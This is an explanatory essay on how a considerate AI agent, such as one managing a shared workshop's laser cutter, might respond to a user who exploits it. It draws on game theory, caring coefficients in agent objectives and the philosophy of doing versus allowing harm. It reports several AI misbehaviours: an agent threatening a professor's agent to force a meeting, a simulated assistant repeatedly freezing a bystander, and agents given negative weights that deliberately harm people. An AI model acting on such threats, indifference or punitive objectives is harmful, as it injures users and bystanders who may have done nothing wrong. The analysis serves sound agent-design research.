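# Withdrawing Consideration from People Who Defect versus Imposing Costs on Them

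## Why a considerate AI needs a response to people who exploit it

An AI agent is software that acts on its own to pursue a goal, such as booking rooms, ordering supplies or negotiating a price. A considerate agent has an objective that gives positive weight to the welfare of the other people its actions affect. People can exploit this by accepting everything the agent gives up for them and doing nothing in return. Game theorists call someone who takes the benefit of another's cooperation without doing their own part a defector. An agent facing a defector can stop looking after that person's interests, or it can go further and act to make the person worse off. Moral philosophers and game theorists have long argued over that choice, and anyone who builds agents that share calendars, budgets and machines with many users now faces it too.

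Suppose a members' workshop has one laser cutter, and an AI agent manages its calendar. The agent also needs the cutter to make parts for the repair orders that pay the workshop's rent. When a member asks for a slot the agent is holding, the agent gives it up. In return, members release slots they don't need so that the agent can use them for repair jobs. One member, Ruben, notices that the agent gives way every time he asks. He starts asking for every slot in the week, uses perhaps half of them, and releases none. The agent keeps agreeing, so the repair orders run late and the other members can't book the cutter even when it is idle.

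The workshop is invented, but real agents give way similarly. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a modified version of the company's Claude model ran a small shop in the office lunchroom, and employees goaded it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. The calendar tests in Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* are closer to Ruben's case. In these tests, an assistant agent manages one person's calendar, and a second agent with exactly opposite preferences asks for a meeting. The assistants nearly always booked the meeting, but they tended to accept the slots the requester preferred. When the requester set out to manipulate them, three of the four models rarely refused. In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran their own meeting-scheduling tests and attributed the weakness to training, since agents that learn to be helpful can be gullible.

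Giving each member a separate agent and letting the agents bargain might avoid the problem, but it may also serve the group less well. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared the two arrangements over shared budgets, calendars, group orders and software releases, and by default the single agent did better in all four settings. When researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs, one agent serving everybody reached 64% of the best achievable value with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 model, against 30% for a team with one agent per researcher. Some teams caught up once they had a leader or clearer instructions. There is still a good case for putting one agent in charge of the laser cutter, but a member who learns to exploit that agent leaves every other member worse off.

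### What the agent's objective contains

An agent built without consideration for others can harm people its objective leaves out. A robot told only to fetch coffee would push through the queue without meaning any harm, because its objective gives no weight to the other customers. Amodei and colleagues, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), warned that an objective covering only one aspect of the world may "implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment". Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, gave a simulated robot an adjustable level of selfishness and found that it harmed a cat in the same room more often at more selfish settings.

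*Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) proposed the version of the remedy that most of what follows builds on. Explaining it requires a few terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error. A reward is a number the agent receives after each action; the workshop agent might receive 1 for each repair job it finishes. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every situation the agent may meet. The return is the sum of all rewards still to come, usually with later ones given less weight. A value function gives the return someone can expect from each situation if they follow a particular policy. Ruben has a value function too, and his expected return is higher on a morning when the cutter is free and the sheet of plywood he needs is on the shelf.

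In its simplest form, the considerate agent's objective is then

own reward + α × (the other person's expected future return)

where α is the caring coefficient, the number that sets how much the other person's welfare counts. The return is "expected" because the agent does not know exactly what other people want. It holds several candidate value functions, each with a probability, and takes the weighted average. In the original formula the agent collects this second term once, on finishing its task, so the term scores the state in which the agent leaves the world for whoever comes next. (The full version also puts a coefficient on the agent's own reward, here set to 1, and discounts the second term.)

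When α is zero, the agent gives no weight to other people. As α rises, it accepts larger losses for their sake. If leaving the cutter clean loses the workshop agent 1 unit and gains the next user 5, the agent cleans it whenever α is above 0.2. Alamdari and colleagues use the example of a shared toolshed, where a worker who keeps a tool all shift, long after finishing with it, delays everyone else who needs it. A considerate agent weighs the trouble of walking back to return the tool against their delay. Their later paper, *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024), applies the idea to a student kitchen, where a robot cook cleans up and does not finish the milk.

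This work assumes that the other people in the model follow fixed policies. They may benefit from the agent's care, but they never learn from it, so nobody discovers that the agent always gives way, and exploitation cannot develop. Ruben does learn, and describing what he learns requires a different tool.

### What exploitation earns

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In the workshop, the agent cooperates by giving up slots on request, and Ruben cooperates by releasing the slots he does not need. The payoffs below are from *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019). The agent's payoff comes first in each cell.

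| | Ruben cooperates | Ruben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Agent defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs have standard letters. T = 4 is the temptation payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R = 3 goes to each player when both cooperate, P = 1 goes to each when both defect, and S = 0 goes to a player who cooperates while the other defects. The dilemma arises because T > R > P > S. A player gets one more point by defecting, whatever the other does, but two defectors get only 1 each, while two cooperators get 3 each. A further condition, 2R > T + S, means that players do better by always cooperating than by taking turns exploiting each other.

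A purely selfish agent would defect here. A considerate agent adds Ruben's payoff, weighted by a coefficient α, to its own. If Ruben cooperates, it scores 3 + 3α by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If Ruben defects, it scores 4α by cooperating and 1 + α by defecting. In both cases, cooperating scores higher once α is above one third. An agent with a coefficient of 0.5 therefore gives up its slots whatever Ruben does. When Ruben defects, it scores 2 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting too, because half of Ruben's payoff counts toward its score. An agent with a coefficient of 0.2 keeps its slots whatever anyone does, so it treats members who do their part no better than Ruben.

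With these payoffs, then, no fixed coefficient makes an agent treat cooperators and defectors differently, because the two thresholds happen to coincide. With some other payoffs, a range of fixed coefficients would lead the agent to cooperate with cooperators and defect on defectors. With others, a range of coefficients has the opposite effect. If the temptation payoff rises from 4 to 5, for example, an agent with a coefficient of 0.5 cooperates with defectors and defects on cooperators.

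If the agent always cooperates, Ruben earns 4 points a week by defecting and 3 by cooperating. Over ten weeks, defecting raises his total from 30 points to 40 and lowers the agent's from 30 to 0. Raising the coefficient does not help, because it only makes the agent rate this result more highly.

Repetition ought to give the agent some protection. Players who meet again and can see what the other did last time can make their cooperation depend on it, which theorists call direct reciprocity. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation among AI agents, cites the best-known example, political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournament for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A strategy called tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move, did particularly well. If Ruben defected against tit-for-tat for ten weeks, he would get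 4 points in the first week and 1 point in each of the other nine, for a total of 13. How much this threat deters defection depends on conditions that need a separate calculation. The unconditionally considerate agent has the same record of Ruben's conduct but doesn't use it.

An experiment suggests that some people would behave like Ruben. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) studied a game in which the first player can trust the second, who then either splits the proceeds evenly or keeps everything. Second players in the United States repaid a trusting human 75% of the time and a trusting AI 34% of the time. They already knew that the first player had cooperated, so fear of being let down cannot explain the difference. In Japan the figures were 66% and 56%, a difference that was not statistically significant, which suggests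 that people's readiness to exploit machines depends partly on culture.

Those were single encounters for small sums. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026), Chinese students played ten rounds, each with a new partner, and could exchange messages first. People cooperated less with AI agents that always cooperated than they did with other people. Agents instructed to be fair, which sometimes defected, drew about as much cooperation as humans did. Nobody met the same partner twice, so fear of retaliation from that partner cannot explain the difference, and players had nothing to gain from testing how much an agent would tolerate.

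Artificial agents also learn to exploit cooperators without being told to. Anastassacos and colleagues let selfish learning agents choose partners based on each candidate's last move. At first the agents defected on everyone. Many then learned to choose partners who had cooperated and defect on them.

### Two candidate responses

The obvious repair is a coefficient that changes with the other person's conduct. Alamdari and colleagues make this possible by allowing each person a separate coefficient. In agent design, *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) likewise sets out to build an agent that pushes towards cooperation and that free-riders cannot easily exploit. The difficulty is deciding what should happen to the defector.

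The milder possible response is withdrawal, which has two forms. In withdrawing help, the agent stops giving Ruben its own slots and stops reordering his plywood, but still takes care not to hurt him. In indifference, his coefficient drops to zero, so the agent would fill the room with fumes while he is standing there if running the job then saved ten minutes. The harsher response is imposing costs, where the agent acts to make Ruben worse off, for instance by wiping his saved designs. This corresponds to a coefficient below zero in the formula, and Alamdari and colleagues warn that someone could set their coefficients to reduce other people's wellbeing on purpose.

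The payoff table does not distinguish withdrawing consideration from imposing a cost. When the agent switches from cooperating to defecting, Ruben's payoff for defecting drops from 4 to 1, whether he has lost a favour or suffered an injury. Telling the two apart requires a baseline for judging whether a person has been harmed or merely not helped, and game theory does not supply one.

A designer choosing between withdrawing consideration and imposing costs has to decide whether withdrawal, the milder response, deters enough and whether it avoids licensing harm to people. If Ruben doesn't mind the withdrawal because another workshop down the road will have him, the case for something harsher is stronger. Indifference is the form of withdrawal most likely to license harm, because it directs at one chosen person the same disregard the coffee robot showed, which considerate agents were meant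 to end.

### Who counts as a defector

Both questions assume that the agent has identified a defector, but that word describes only what someone did. The agent sees only that Ruben takes slots and returns none. His calendar software may be failing to send his releases. He may be fourteen and using the workshop on his mother's membership, and nobody may have told him the rule. His employer may have threatened to sack him unless he keeps the machine booked.

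Chugh and colleagues call agents "faulty" if they are incompetent, temporarily unavailable, misconfigured, compromised or malicious, and they found that it is often impossible to tell honest messages from strategic deception. In one of their tests, pressure led to what could look like defection. A student's agent threatened to report a professor for discrimination unless the professor's agent dropped an earlier commitment and met with the student instead. In some runs the professor's agent gave in, and whoever had the earlier appointment would have seen the broken commitment but not the threat.

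An agent that rightly punishes a defector can be mistaken for one. The learners that Anastassacos and colleagues trained could see only one past move per partner, so an agent that had just defected to punish a defector looked like a defector itself, and other agents then chose it less often. A small share of defections in that simulation were accidents, because the agents explored by picking a move at random in one round out of twenty. An agent that responds to defection is therefore judging a person from limited evidence, and some of the people it judges will have done nothing wrong.

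## Listing the responses, from full consideration to deliberate harm

A designer who learns that Ruben takes every slot and releases none will probably want the workshop agent to stop looking after him. That could mean withdrawing help or being indifferent to him. These are different settings of the agent's objective, and indifference can harm him far more than withdrawing help.

### How the objective counts another person's welfare

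Alamdari and colleagues wrote several versions of the considerate objective. The simplest, described above, rewards the agent both for avoiding damage and for doing favours. In their kitchen simulations, published in 2022, an agent with a coefficient of 1 took an extra step to close the fridge, because leaving it open would have ruined the next cook's ingredients. In another task, it took a step to turn on an oven it didn't need, which saved the next cook two steps.

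Another version penalises only negative change. Write V(start) for the other person's expected return before the agent acts, and V(end) for their expected return when it finishes. The objective becomes

own reward + α × the smaller of V(end) and V(start)

The agent's score falls if it leaves the next cook worse off than it found them, but doesn't rise if it leaves them better off. It would therefore still close the fridge, but would have no reason to turn on the oven. When the agent has several guesses about what the next cook wants, it makes this comparison for each guess and then averages the results, so an improvement under one guess cannot cancel damage under another.

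A simulation with six agents and one doll shows how much the versions can differ. Each agent enters by its own door, wants to play with the doll and loses a point for every step. The agent that goes first decides where to leave the doll for the next one. When its reward includes the others' average expected return, it leaves the doll close to most of them. When its reward includes only the worst case, it minimises the distance for the agent furthest away. When it loses points only for negative change, it puts the doll back where it was, because any other place would be worse for one of the six.

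When the agent has a separate coefficient for each person, equal coefficients mean equal concern only if the agent measures everyone's returns on the same scale. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that suitable coefficients may be hard to find.

Lowering someone's coefficient can increase the agent's concern for them. In one variant, meant to capture fairness, the agent multiplies each person's expected return by that person's coefficient and receives only the smallest result. Suppose Ruben and another member, Ana, each expect a return of 10, and the designer cuts Ruben's coefficient from 1 to 0.5. Ruben's result is now the smallest, at 5, so the agent works to help him and neglects Ana. If his coefficient is zero, the smallest result is 0 whatever the agent does, so it stops working for either of them.

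### The garden

Alamdari and colleagues use a garden example to show the effect of giving each person's return a separate coefficient. The agent, Alice and Bob each cross a grid to the same exit and lose 1 point per step. Alice has a garden on the shortest path and loses 20 points if someone walks through it. The agent gives its own return and Bob's a coefficient of 1, and only Alice's coefficient varies. At 0, the agent walks through the garden. At 1, it takes the longer way round. At 10, it loses 50 points to build a fence, which also keeps Bob out and makes his walk longer.

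The agent takes the detour to avoid damaging Alice's garden and builds the fence to protect it from Bob. If Alice turned out to be a defector and the agent cut her coefficient from 10 to 1, it would still take the detour but would no longer build the fence. If it cut the coefficient to 0, it would do neither.

A single coefficient separates protection from restraint here only because of the numbers in this example. The agent walks round when 20 × α exceeds the number of extra steps. It builds the fence when 20 × α exceeds 50 plus Bob's extra steps, which requires an α somewhat above 2.5. Now suppose that the way round takes 30 extra steps, and that the agent can give up 1 point to shut a gate and keep out a deer that would do 20 points of damage. With a coefficient of 1, the agent would shut the gate, because 20 is more than 1, but would walk through the flowers, because 20 is less than 30.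 The agent uses the coefficient to weigh Alice's benefit against what it would give up, whether it would be helping her or only refraining from hurting her.

### Separate weights for help and harm

To stop helping someone reliably without starting to hurt them, an agent needs two weights. Alamdari and colleagues do not write down an objective of this kind for one person, but their expected-return and negative-change formulas combine into one. Call the amount by which V(end) exceeds V(start) the person's gain, and the amount by which it falls short their loss. At least one of the two is always zero. The combined objective is

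own reward + h × gain − k × loss

where h is the help weight and k is the harm weight. If both equal α, the agent behaves as it would under the expected-return version, because the two objectives differ only by a constant that it cannot affect. If h is zero and k equals α, it behaves as it would under the version that penalises only negative change.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, had already separated benefit from harm for another purpose. They imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, while another cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way 80% survive, but the second treatment kills some patients who would have recovered without it, and they make up a tenth of all patients. Richens and colleagues measure benefit and harm against a default action, here no treatment, and multiply the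 harm by 1 + λ. An agent with any λ above zero then prefers the first treatment, which kills nobody.

In this report's notation, their agent has a help weight of 1 and a harm weight of 1 + λ. They call an agent with λ = 0 "harm indifferent" because it will accept more harm in exchange for an equal increase in benefit. That agent still counts every loss in full, so it is fully considerate as this report uses the term. By contrast, an agent that is indifferent to a defector gives the defector's losses no weight.

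A positive harm weight does not prevent every injury. Alamdari and colleagues caution that an agent penalised only for negative change might still cause harmful side effects while "doing just enough good to counterbalance them". For example, the workshop agent might use up plywood worth 4 points to Ruben but leave the cutter newly aligned, which is also worth 4 points to him. His total would not change, so the agent would incur no penalty. This matters especially with a defector, because an agent with a help weight of zero has no reason to do him a favour except to offset an injury.

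Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, raise a different objection to decisions based on harm and benefit. In their invented example, doctors can leave latent tuberculosis untreated or treat it with strong or weak antibiotics. At least half of patients would do better on strong antibiotics than untreated, and at least half would do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, but at least two-thirds would do better untreated than on weak antibiotics. A doctor who switches whenever a change helps at least as many patients as it harms will therefore move from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, which are worse for most patients than no treatment.

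The doctor goes wrong by changing the baseline at each switch. An agent that scores every option against the same V(start) gives each option one number, so its rankings cannot be circular. The ranking can still change if the designer picks a different baseline, and philosophers disagree about which baseline is right.

### The four responses

Different settings of the two weights give four responses to a defector. The last column shows what each would mean for Alice's garden, assuming the positive weights are as high as 10.

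| Response | Help weight | Harm weight | In the garden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full consideration | Positive | Positive | Builds the fence and walks round |
| Withdrawing help | Zero | Positive | Builds no fence but walks round |
| Indifference | Zero | Zero | Walks through, if that is shorter |
| Imposing costs | Zero or negative | Negative | Goes out of its way to trample the flowers |

An agent with a negative help weight is willing to spend effort to keep someone from benefiting. Suppose one of the workshop agent's jobs leaves an offcut that Ruben could use. With a help weight of zero, the agent leaves the offcut wherever is convenient. With a negative one, it takes the trouble to throw the offcut away. Ruben ends up no worse off than before the job, but throwing the offcut away counts as imposing costs even when the harm weight is still positive.

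"Stop protecting defectors" could mean withdrawing help, so that the agent no longer shields Alice from Bob, or indifference, so that the agent no longer takes care not to harm her itself. If a designer writes the instruction with the fence in mind but implements it by setting Alice's only coefficient to zero, the agent will walk over her flowers.

Experiments with zero weights suggest that the second reading is serious. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated an assistant that serves one user while a bystander pursues their own goals in the same small grid. The assistant's objective gave the bystander's interests zero weight. The researchers measured how much the bystander's actions influenced what happened next, and compared this with the bystander's influence when the assistant moved at random. Depending on the assistant's abilities and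 training objective, the bystander lost influence in 27% to 96% of the grid layouts.

In one layout, the bystander started trapped behind a box in a corner. The assistant could have moved the box but learned to leave it, because the user never needed to go there. In another, the assistant could freeze the bystander for three time steps, and it did so repeatedly when the bystander tried to move near the user. An agent that had only withdrawn help might also leave the box in place, but a large enough harm weight would keep it from freezing anyone. An indifferent agent has no reason to move the box or to avoid freezing the bystander.

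Yang and colleagues also found that the damage depended heavily on the assistant's objective. Among assistants that could freeze the bystander, those trained to work out the user's goal reduced the bystander's influence in 96% of layouts, compared with 27% for those trained to increase the user's own influence over events. Neither objective mentioned the bystander. Indifference is therefore a poor sanction, because the designer who chooses it does not control how severe it will be. The workshop agent might do Ruben no harm for months, then injure him badly on the first day that doing so saves it time.

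Withdrawing help can also be severe if the person is in danger. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation based on the Chinese story of Sima Guang, a boy who smashed a vat to save a child who had fallen into it. The simulated agent has separate weights for avoiding damage to its surroundings and for the welfare of others. It rescued the trapped person in more than 99% of episodes when it used both weights, but in at most 0.3% when it used only the first, because a rescue meant breaking the vat.

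That experiment doesn't match the four responses exactly, because its damage term covers the surroundings in general and its welfare term covers both helping and hurting. Still, an agent that gives no weight to helping someone will leave them in the vat, and a designer may not want to treat even a persistent defector that way.

### How much each response takes away

Another experiment by Alamdari and colleagues can be used to quantify the responses. Two agents enter a grid called Craft World together, and each has to make a box and leave. Each needs wood, a hammer and the factory's only key. An agent loses one point per step, and 100 if it cannot finish its box because the key has gone. The second agent follows a fixed routine. The first learns its behaviour, and its reward at each step includes the second's reward multiplied by a coefficient, α. It learned three behaviours, depending on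 α.

| Coefficient α | What the first agent does | Its score | The other's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 1/90 to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

Both thresholds follow from the scores. The agent maximises its own score plus α times the other's, so the three behaviours are worth

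leaving with the key: −24 − 123α

returning the key: −25 − 33α

letting the other go first: −33 − 25α

Returning the key beats leaving with it when 90α > 1, or α > 1/90. Letting the other go first beats returning the key when 8α > 8, or α > 1. In general, the agent makes a sacrifice when α exceeds its loss divided by the other party's gain.

Suppose the second agent is a defector and the first agent has been letting it go first. If the first agent lowers its coefficient to somewhere between 1/90 and 1, it recovers 8 of the 9 points it was giving up. The defector loses 8 points, but only the benefit of being deferred to. If the first agent instead becomes indifferent by lowering the coefficient to zero, the defector loses another 90 points and the first agent gains only 1 more. Someone might still argue for indifference as a deterrent, but that extra point is too little to justify it as self-protection.

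For Ruben, the 8 points are like having first pick of the slots, while the 90 are like finding that the agent has locked the workshop and taken the key. Whether the 8 count as a favour withdrawn or a small harm depends on the baseline. Having to wait for the key is a loss if the second agent would otherwise have had it to itself, but if the two would otherwise have taken turns, going first was a favour.

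A coefficient of 0.02 for defectors would be enough to make the agent return the key, but a coefficient that small works only when the agent has to give up very little to avoid the harm. At 0.02, the agent would not give up 1 point to save the defector from losing 40, since 40 × 0.02 is only 0.8. If the designer keeps a separate harm weight at its usual level, they can remove the help without making the defector's injuries count for less.

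The effect of reducing consideration also depends on its starting level, because some agents give away too much. In a version of Craft World where the second agent arrives after the first has left, a highly considerate first agent carried extra materials to the factory for the second. Alamdari and colleagues found that this lowered the first agent's reward a lot and raised the second's only a little, so their average reward fell. Cutting a coefficient that high would raise the pair's average reward, whether or not the second agent was a defector.

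### Below zero

An agent that lowers a single coefficient each time someone misbehaves has no natural place to stop. In *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, Charness and Rabin (2002) found a similar pattern in people. They asked participants whether they would give up 25 units of money so that another person received 750 instead of 400. In Barcelona 48% agreed, and in Berkeley 50% did. When the other person had first passed up an even split of 550 each, only 7% and 18% agreed. Charness and Rabin call this "concern withdrawal".

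They also fitted a model in which each person puts a weight on the other's payoff, much like a caring coefficient. The estimated weight was about 0.42 when the other person was worse off and about 0.02 when the other was better off. Misbehaviour lowered either weight by about 0.11. This left a weight of about 0.31 for a worse-off offender, which is still kind but less so, and about −0.09 for a better-off one, which is slightly hostile.

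Charness and Rabin's fuller model separates ignoring people from hurting them. Some of its parameters reduce the weight on an undeserving person's payoff, but never below zero. Another parameter, when positive, can add a desire to hurt that person. A designer who wants to withdraw consideration without punishing anyone needs the same separation and a rule that keeps the weights from going negative.

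The caring coefficients have no such limit and can be any real numbers, so making one negative is enough for the misuse that Alamdari and colleagues warned of. They add that giving different people different coefficients could make unfair treatment systematic as easily as fair treatment.

It may also be hard to tell from an agent's behaviour that its coefficient has become negative. In the Craft World formulas, a coefficient of −1 makes leaving with the key worth 99, returning it worth 8 and letting the other go first worth −8. The hostile agent therefore leaves with the key, as the indifferent one does, and the other party scores −123 either way. To tell the two agents apart by their behaviour, a tester would have to give each a chance to lower its own score slightly in order to hurt someone. Only the hostile agent would do it, and only if the harm was large enough.

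## Deciding whether a withdrawal does harm or allows it

An agent that has stopped helping Ruben but still avoids harming him has to know which of its actions would harm him. Often this is obvious. Turning down his request for another slot withholds a favour, while cutting repair parts out of his plywood harms him. But suppose that last spring the agent wrote a small program that shuts off the laser when a sensor detects smoke. If it deletes the program and Ruben's next job catches fire, it is less clear whether the agent has burned his work or only stopped protecting it. The loss falls under the harm weight in the first case and the help weight in the second.

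Philosophers treat this as the distinction between doing harm and allowing it, which needs to be clear before we ask whether it has moral weight or applies to machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* separates it from several others that people confuse with it, including those based on intention, certainty and wrongness. A driver can kill someone without noticing, and a person can deliberately let a child drown to inherit a fortune. Likewise, spite alone doesn't turn an agent's refusal to give Ruben a slot into doing harm. Allowing harm can also make it more certain than doing harm would. Small doses of poison may kill a victim who had a 20% chance of surviving them, while the only person able to water a plant guarantees its death by leaving it dry. Finally, allowing harm can be worse than doing it, since killing in self-defence can be acceptable and letting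 one's own children starve is appalling.

### Comparing with a world without the agent

One natural test compares what happened with what would have happened without the agent. Shelly Kagan, a critic of the distinction between doing and allowing harm, gives a counterexample to a simple version of this test, which asks whether the victim would have been better off if the agent had never existed. A king's younger son squanders his inheritance and begs his elder brother, now king, for food. The brother refuses and the younger son starves. Had the elder brother never existed, the younger would have inherited the throne and eaten well, so by this test the new king killed his brother, when he plainly only let him starve.

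In Alan Donagan's version, the question is instead what would have happened if the agent had abstained from intervening, as if asleep or in a trance. This gives the right answer about the king, whose brother would have starved while the king slept. Abstaining also translates easily into software, as a program that is running but takes no action. Jonathan Bennett objected with the case of Henry, whose hand is about to jerk in a spasm and set off an alarm, but who holds his hand still. If Henry had abstained, the alarm would have sounded, so on Donagan's test he makes the alarm stay silent, when he seems merely to have refrained from setting it off.

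Kagan also considered asking what would have happened if the agent had reacted differently. This test removes the distinction between doing and allowing harm. If I watch Maude drown, she would have lived had I reacted differently, and the same is true if I push her under.

A case from Frances Howard-Snyder poses a problem for all of these tests. An assassin, Sassan, shoots Victor while a second assassin, Baxter, waits across the street, ready to shoot if Sassan hesitates. Victor would have died without Sassan, yet Sassan clearly killed him. Woollard's *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* attributes the problem to the assumption that whoever does harm must have made a difference to whether it happened. This matters for software because a second system is often ready to do the same task. If two agents both have instructions to wipe Ruben's designs, whichever one wipes them has done more than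 allow the loss, even if the other would otherwise have caused it.

### Tracing the harm to its source

Philippa Foot distinguishes doing harm from allowing it by how the agent is related to the sequence of events that actually led to the harm. On her view, an agent does harm by starting the sequence or by sustaining it when it would otherwise have stopped. An agent allows harm by enabling the sequence through removing an obstacle, or by refraining from preventing it.

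Woollard (2008), in *Doing and Allowing, Threats and Sequences*, illustrates the account with Bennett's examples of a vehicle on a slope. Someone who pushes the vehicle over the cliff initiates its destruction. Someone who sees it rolling and does not put a rock in its way forbears to prevent it. Someone who kicks away a rock that would have stopped it enables it. Woollard's example of sustaining is a heavy rock rolling towards a fork in a tunnel, with a person trapped down one branch. Jones reaches in and pushes the rock down that branch. He didn't start it rolling, but he moves the fatal sequence forward and so does harm. Sassan's case is no longer a difficulty, because he started the sequence that killed Victor, whatever Baxter might have done.

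Foot's distinction between doing harm and allowing it also differs from the distinction between acting and not acting. Foot remarks that an actor who fails to turn up spoils the performance rather than merely allowing it to be spoiled.

Woollard uses another of Kagan's cases to argue that doing harm has to be judged injury by injury, not by whether the person is better off overall. This bears directly on the harm weight. In the case, a king saves his queen from choking and stabs her in the thigh at the same moment. She is better off overall, but he has still harmed her by stabbing her. On Woollard's reading of Foot, an agent that uses up Ruben's plywood has likewise harmed him, even if it makes up the loss by realigning the cutter.

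Foot's account is weakest in distinguishing sustaining a process from enabling it. Pushing a process along and clearing its path can both keep it going when it would otherwise have stopped, and Woollard concludes that Foot does not explain how the two differ.

### Action, inaction and the number of alternatives

Warren Quinn distinguished doing harm from allowing it by the agent's most direct contribution to the harm. If that contribution is an action, the agent does harm, and if it is a failure to act, the agent allows it. Quinn made one important exception. Suppose you are on a train, on your way to save some drowning people, and you see someone tied to the track. You could stop the train, but you let it run because you want to reach the drowning people. Quinn held that you kill the person on the track, because the train's motion counts as your action. If you had some other reason for not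 stopping the train, and would not have minded someone else stopping it, you would only have let the person die.

Suppose the workshop's owner has scheduled an overnight clean-up that will erase Ruben's designs, and the agent can cancel it. On Quinn's account, the agent does harm if it lets the clean-up run because it wants the disk space, and allows harm if it has no use for the space and doesn't bother to cancel. The agent behaves the same way in both cases, so a tester would have to examine what it was trying to achieve. Quinn also left the idea of an action largely unexplained, which makes it hard for a programmer to decide whether "reject request" and "let request expire" are different kinds of thing.

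On Bennett's account, an agent makes a harm happen if most of the ways the agent could have behaved would not have led to it, and allows the harm if most of them would have. Most things I could do this minute would not kill a slug, so if I pour salt on it, I make it die. If the slug is in the path of a car, most things I could do would leave it there to be crushed, so if I leave it there, I allow its death.

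An agent in a grid has few enough possible moves to count, but Quinn found cases where counting gives the wrong answer. In one, dust will settle on an electric circuit and set off a bomb unless Henry moves. Almost any movement would save the victim, so by Bennett's count Henry kills by sitting still. In another, a motion detector will set off the bomb if Henry moves at all, and by the same count, waving an arm merely allows the death. Most people would give the opposite answers. The count also depends on how the designer's software divides up the agent's options, so replacing one "wait" command with twenty ways of being busy could turn a harm done into a harm allowed.

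### Whose protection is it?

Woollard (2013), in *If This Is My Body*, fills the gap in Foot's account with the idea of belonging. In one example, Bob has a snake bite and must reach hospital, while a boulder is rolling towards Victor and a parked car stands in its way. Woollard argues that Bob merely allows the boulder to hit Victor if the car he drives away is his own, but does harm if the car is Victor's, even though his movements are the same.

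Woollard's explanation starts from what she calls substantial facts, which can form part of a causal sequence, such as a boulder's rolling. The absence of a barrier is normally only a background condition, so an agent who contributes to harm solely by removing a barrier normally allows the harm. But if the barrier belongs to the victim, its absence counts as part of the harmful sequence, because the victim has lost protection they already had.

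In this sense, a thing can belong to someone who doesn't legally own it. A rented or borrowed car counts as Bob's while he has the use of it. Likewise, the laser cutter belongs to Ruben during an hour he has booked, although the workshop owns it. The agent therefore takes something of his if it cancels an hour it has confirmed, but withholds something of its own if it refuses him a new one.

On Woollard's account, doing harm means intruding on what belongs to someone else, so the line between doing and allowing harm depends on what each person is entitled to. Woollard accepts that dependence. A designer who adopts this account has to decide who is entitled to what before classifying a withdrawal as doing or allowing harm.

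### Removing a safety net

Deleting the smoke program is a safety-net case, in which someone removes a barrier that was protecting another person from harm. Philosophers have argued over a few such cases, most of them from Jeff McMahan.

In Burning Building, a person jumps from a burning tower and a firefighter sets up a free-standing net below. In one version an enemy of the jumper pulls the net away, and in another the firefighter moves it to catch two other people. In Hospital, a doctor takes one patient off a respirator to save five who have just arrived. In Impoverished Village, your accountant has misunderstood you and is about to sign away 10% of your income to save people in a remote village, and you phone to stop the payment. In Gallows, a man stands on a trapdoor with a noose round his neck, and someone pulls the lever.

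The enemy and the person at the lever seem to kill. The doctor, the firefighter and the owner of the income seem to let people die. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there are four ways of dealing with this:

- Quinn and Bennett treat every removal as doing harm. They then have to explain why cancelling your own donation looks so unlike killing.
- Samuel Rickless, following the usual reading of Foot, treats every removal as allowing harm, and has to explain the enemy.
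- McMahan and Woollard hold that some removals do harm and others allow it.
- Matthew Hanser, Timothy Hall, and Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland place removals in a category of their own.

Rickless explains our judgement as distorted by the enemy's malice. Woollard's overview tests this with two cases in which the remover has the same motive. A man needs a net to save his wife from a nearby fire. If he takes back his own net from under the jumper, he seems to let the jumper die, but if he takes the jumper's net, he seems to kill. Malice cannot explain that difference. Jonathan Schaffer has pointed out that the trigger in many guns works by removing a barrier, so treating every removal as allowing harm would also imply that firing such a gun only allows harm.

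Barry and Øverland hold that people should sacrifice more to avoid doing harm than to avoid removing a barrier, and more to avoid removing a barrier than to avoid merely allowing harm. An agent could follow this by adding a third weight to its objective, between the help weight and the harm weight. Hall's version of the separate category would be harder to reduce to a number, because in it how serious it is to deny someone a resource depends largely on who has a right to that resource.

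### McMahan's test and its critics

McMahan, in *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid* (1993), looked for the criteria people use in these problem cases. Liu's *A Robust Defence of the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing* (2012) quotes the three factors McMahan arrived at: whether the person removing the protection also provided it, whether it sustains itself or needs more from that person, and whether it is already operating. Someone who removes a protection merely allows harm if they provided it and it is either not self-sustaining or not yet operating. Otherwise, they do harm.

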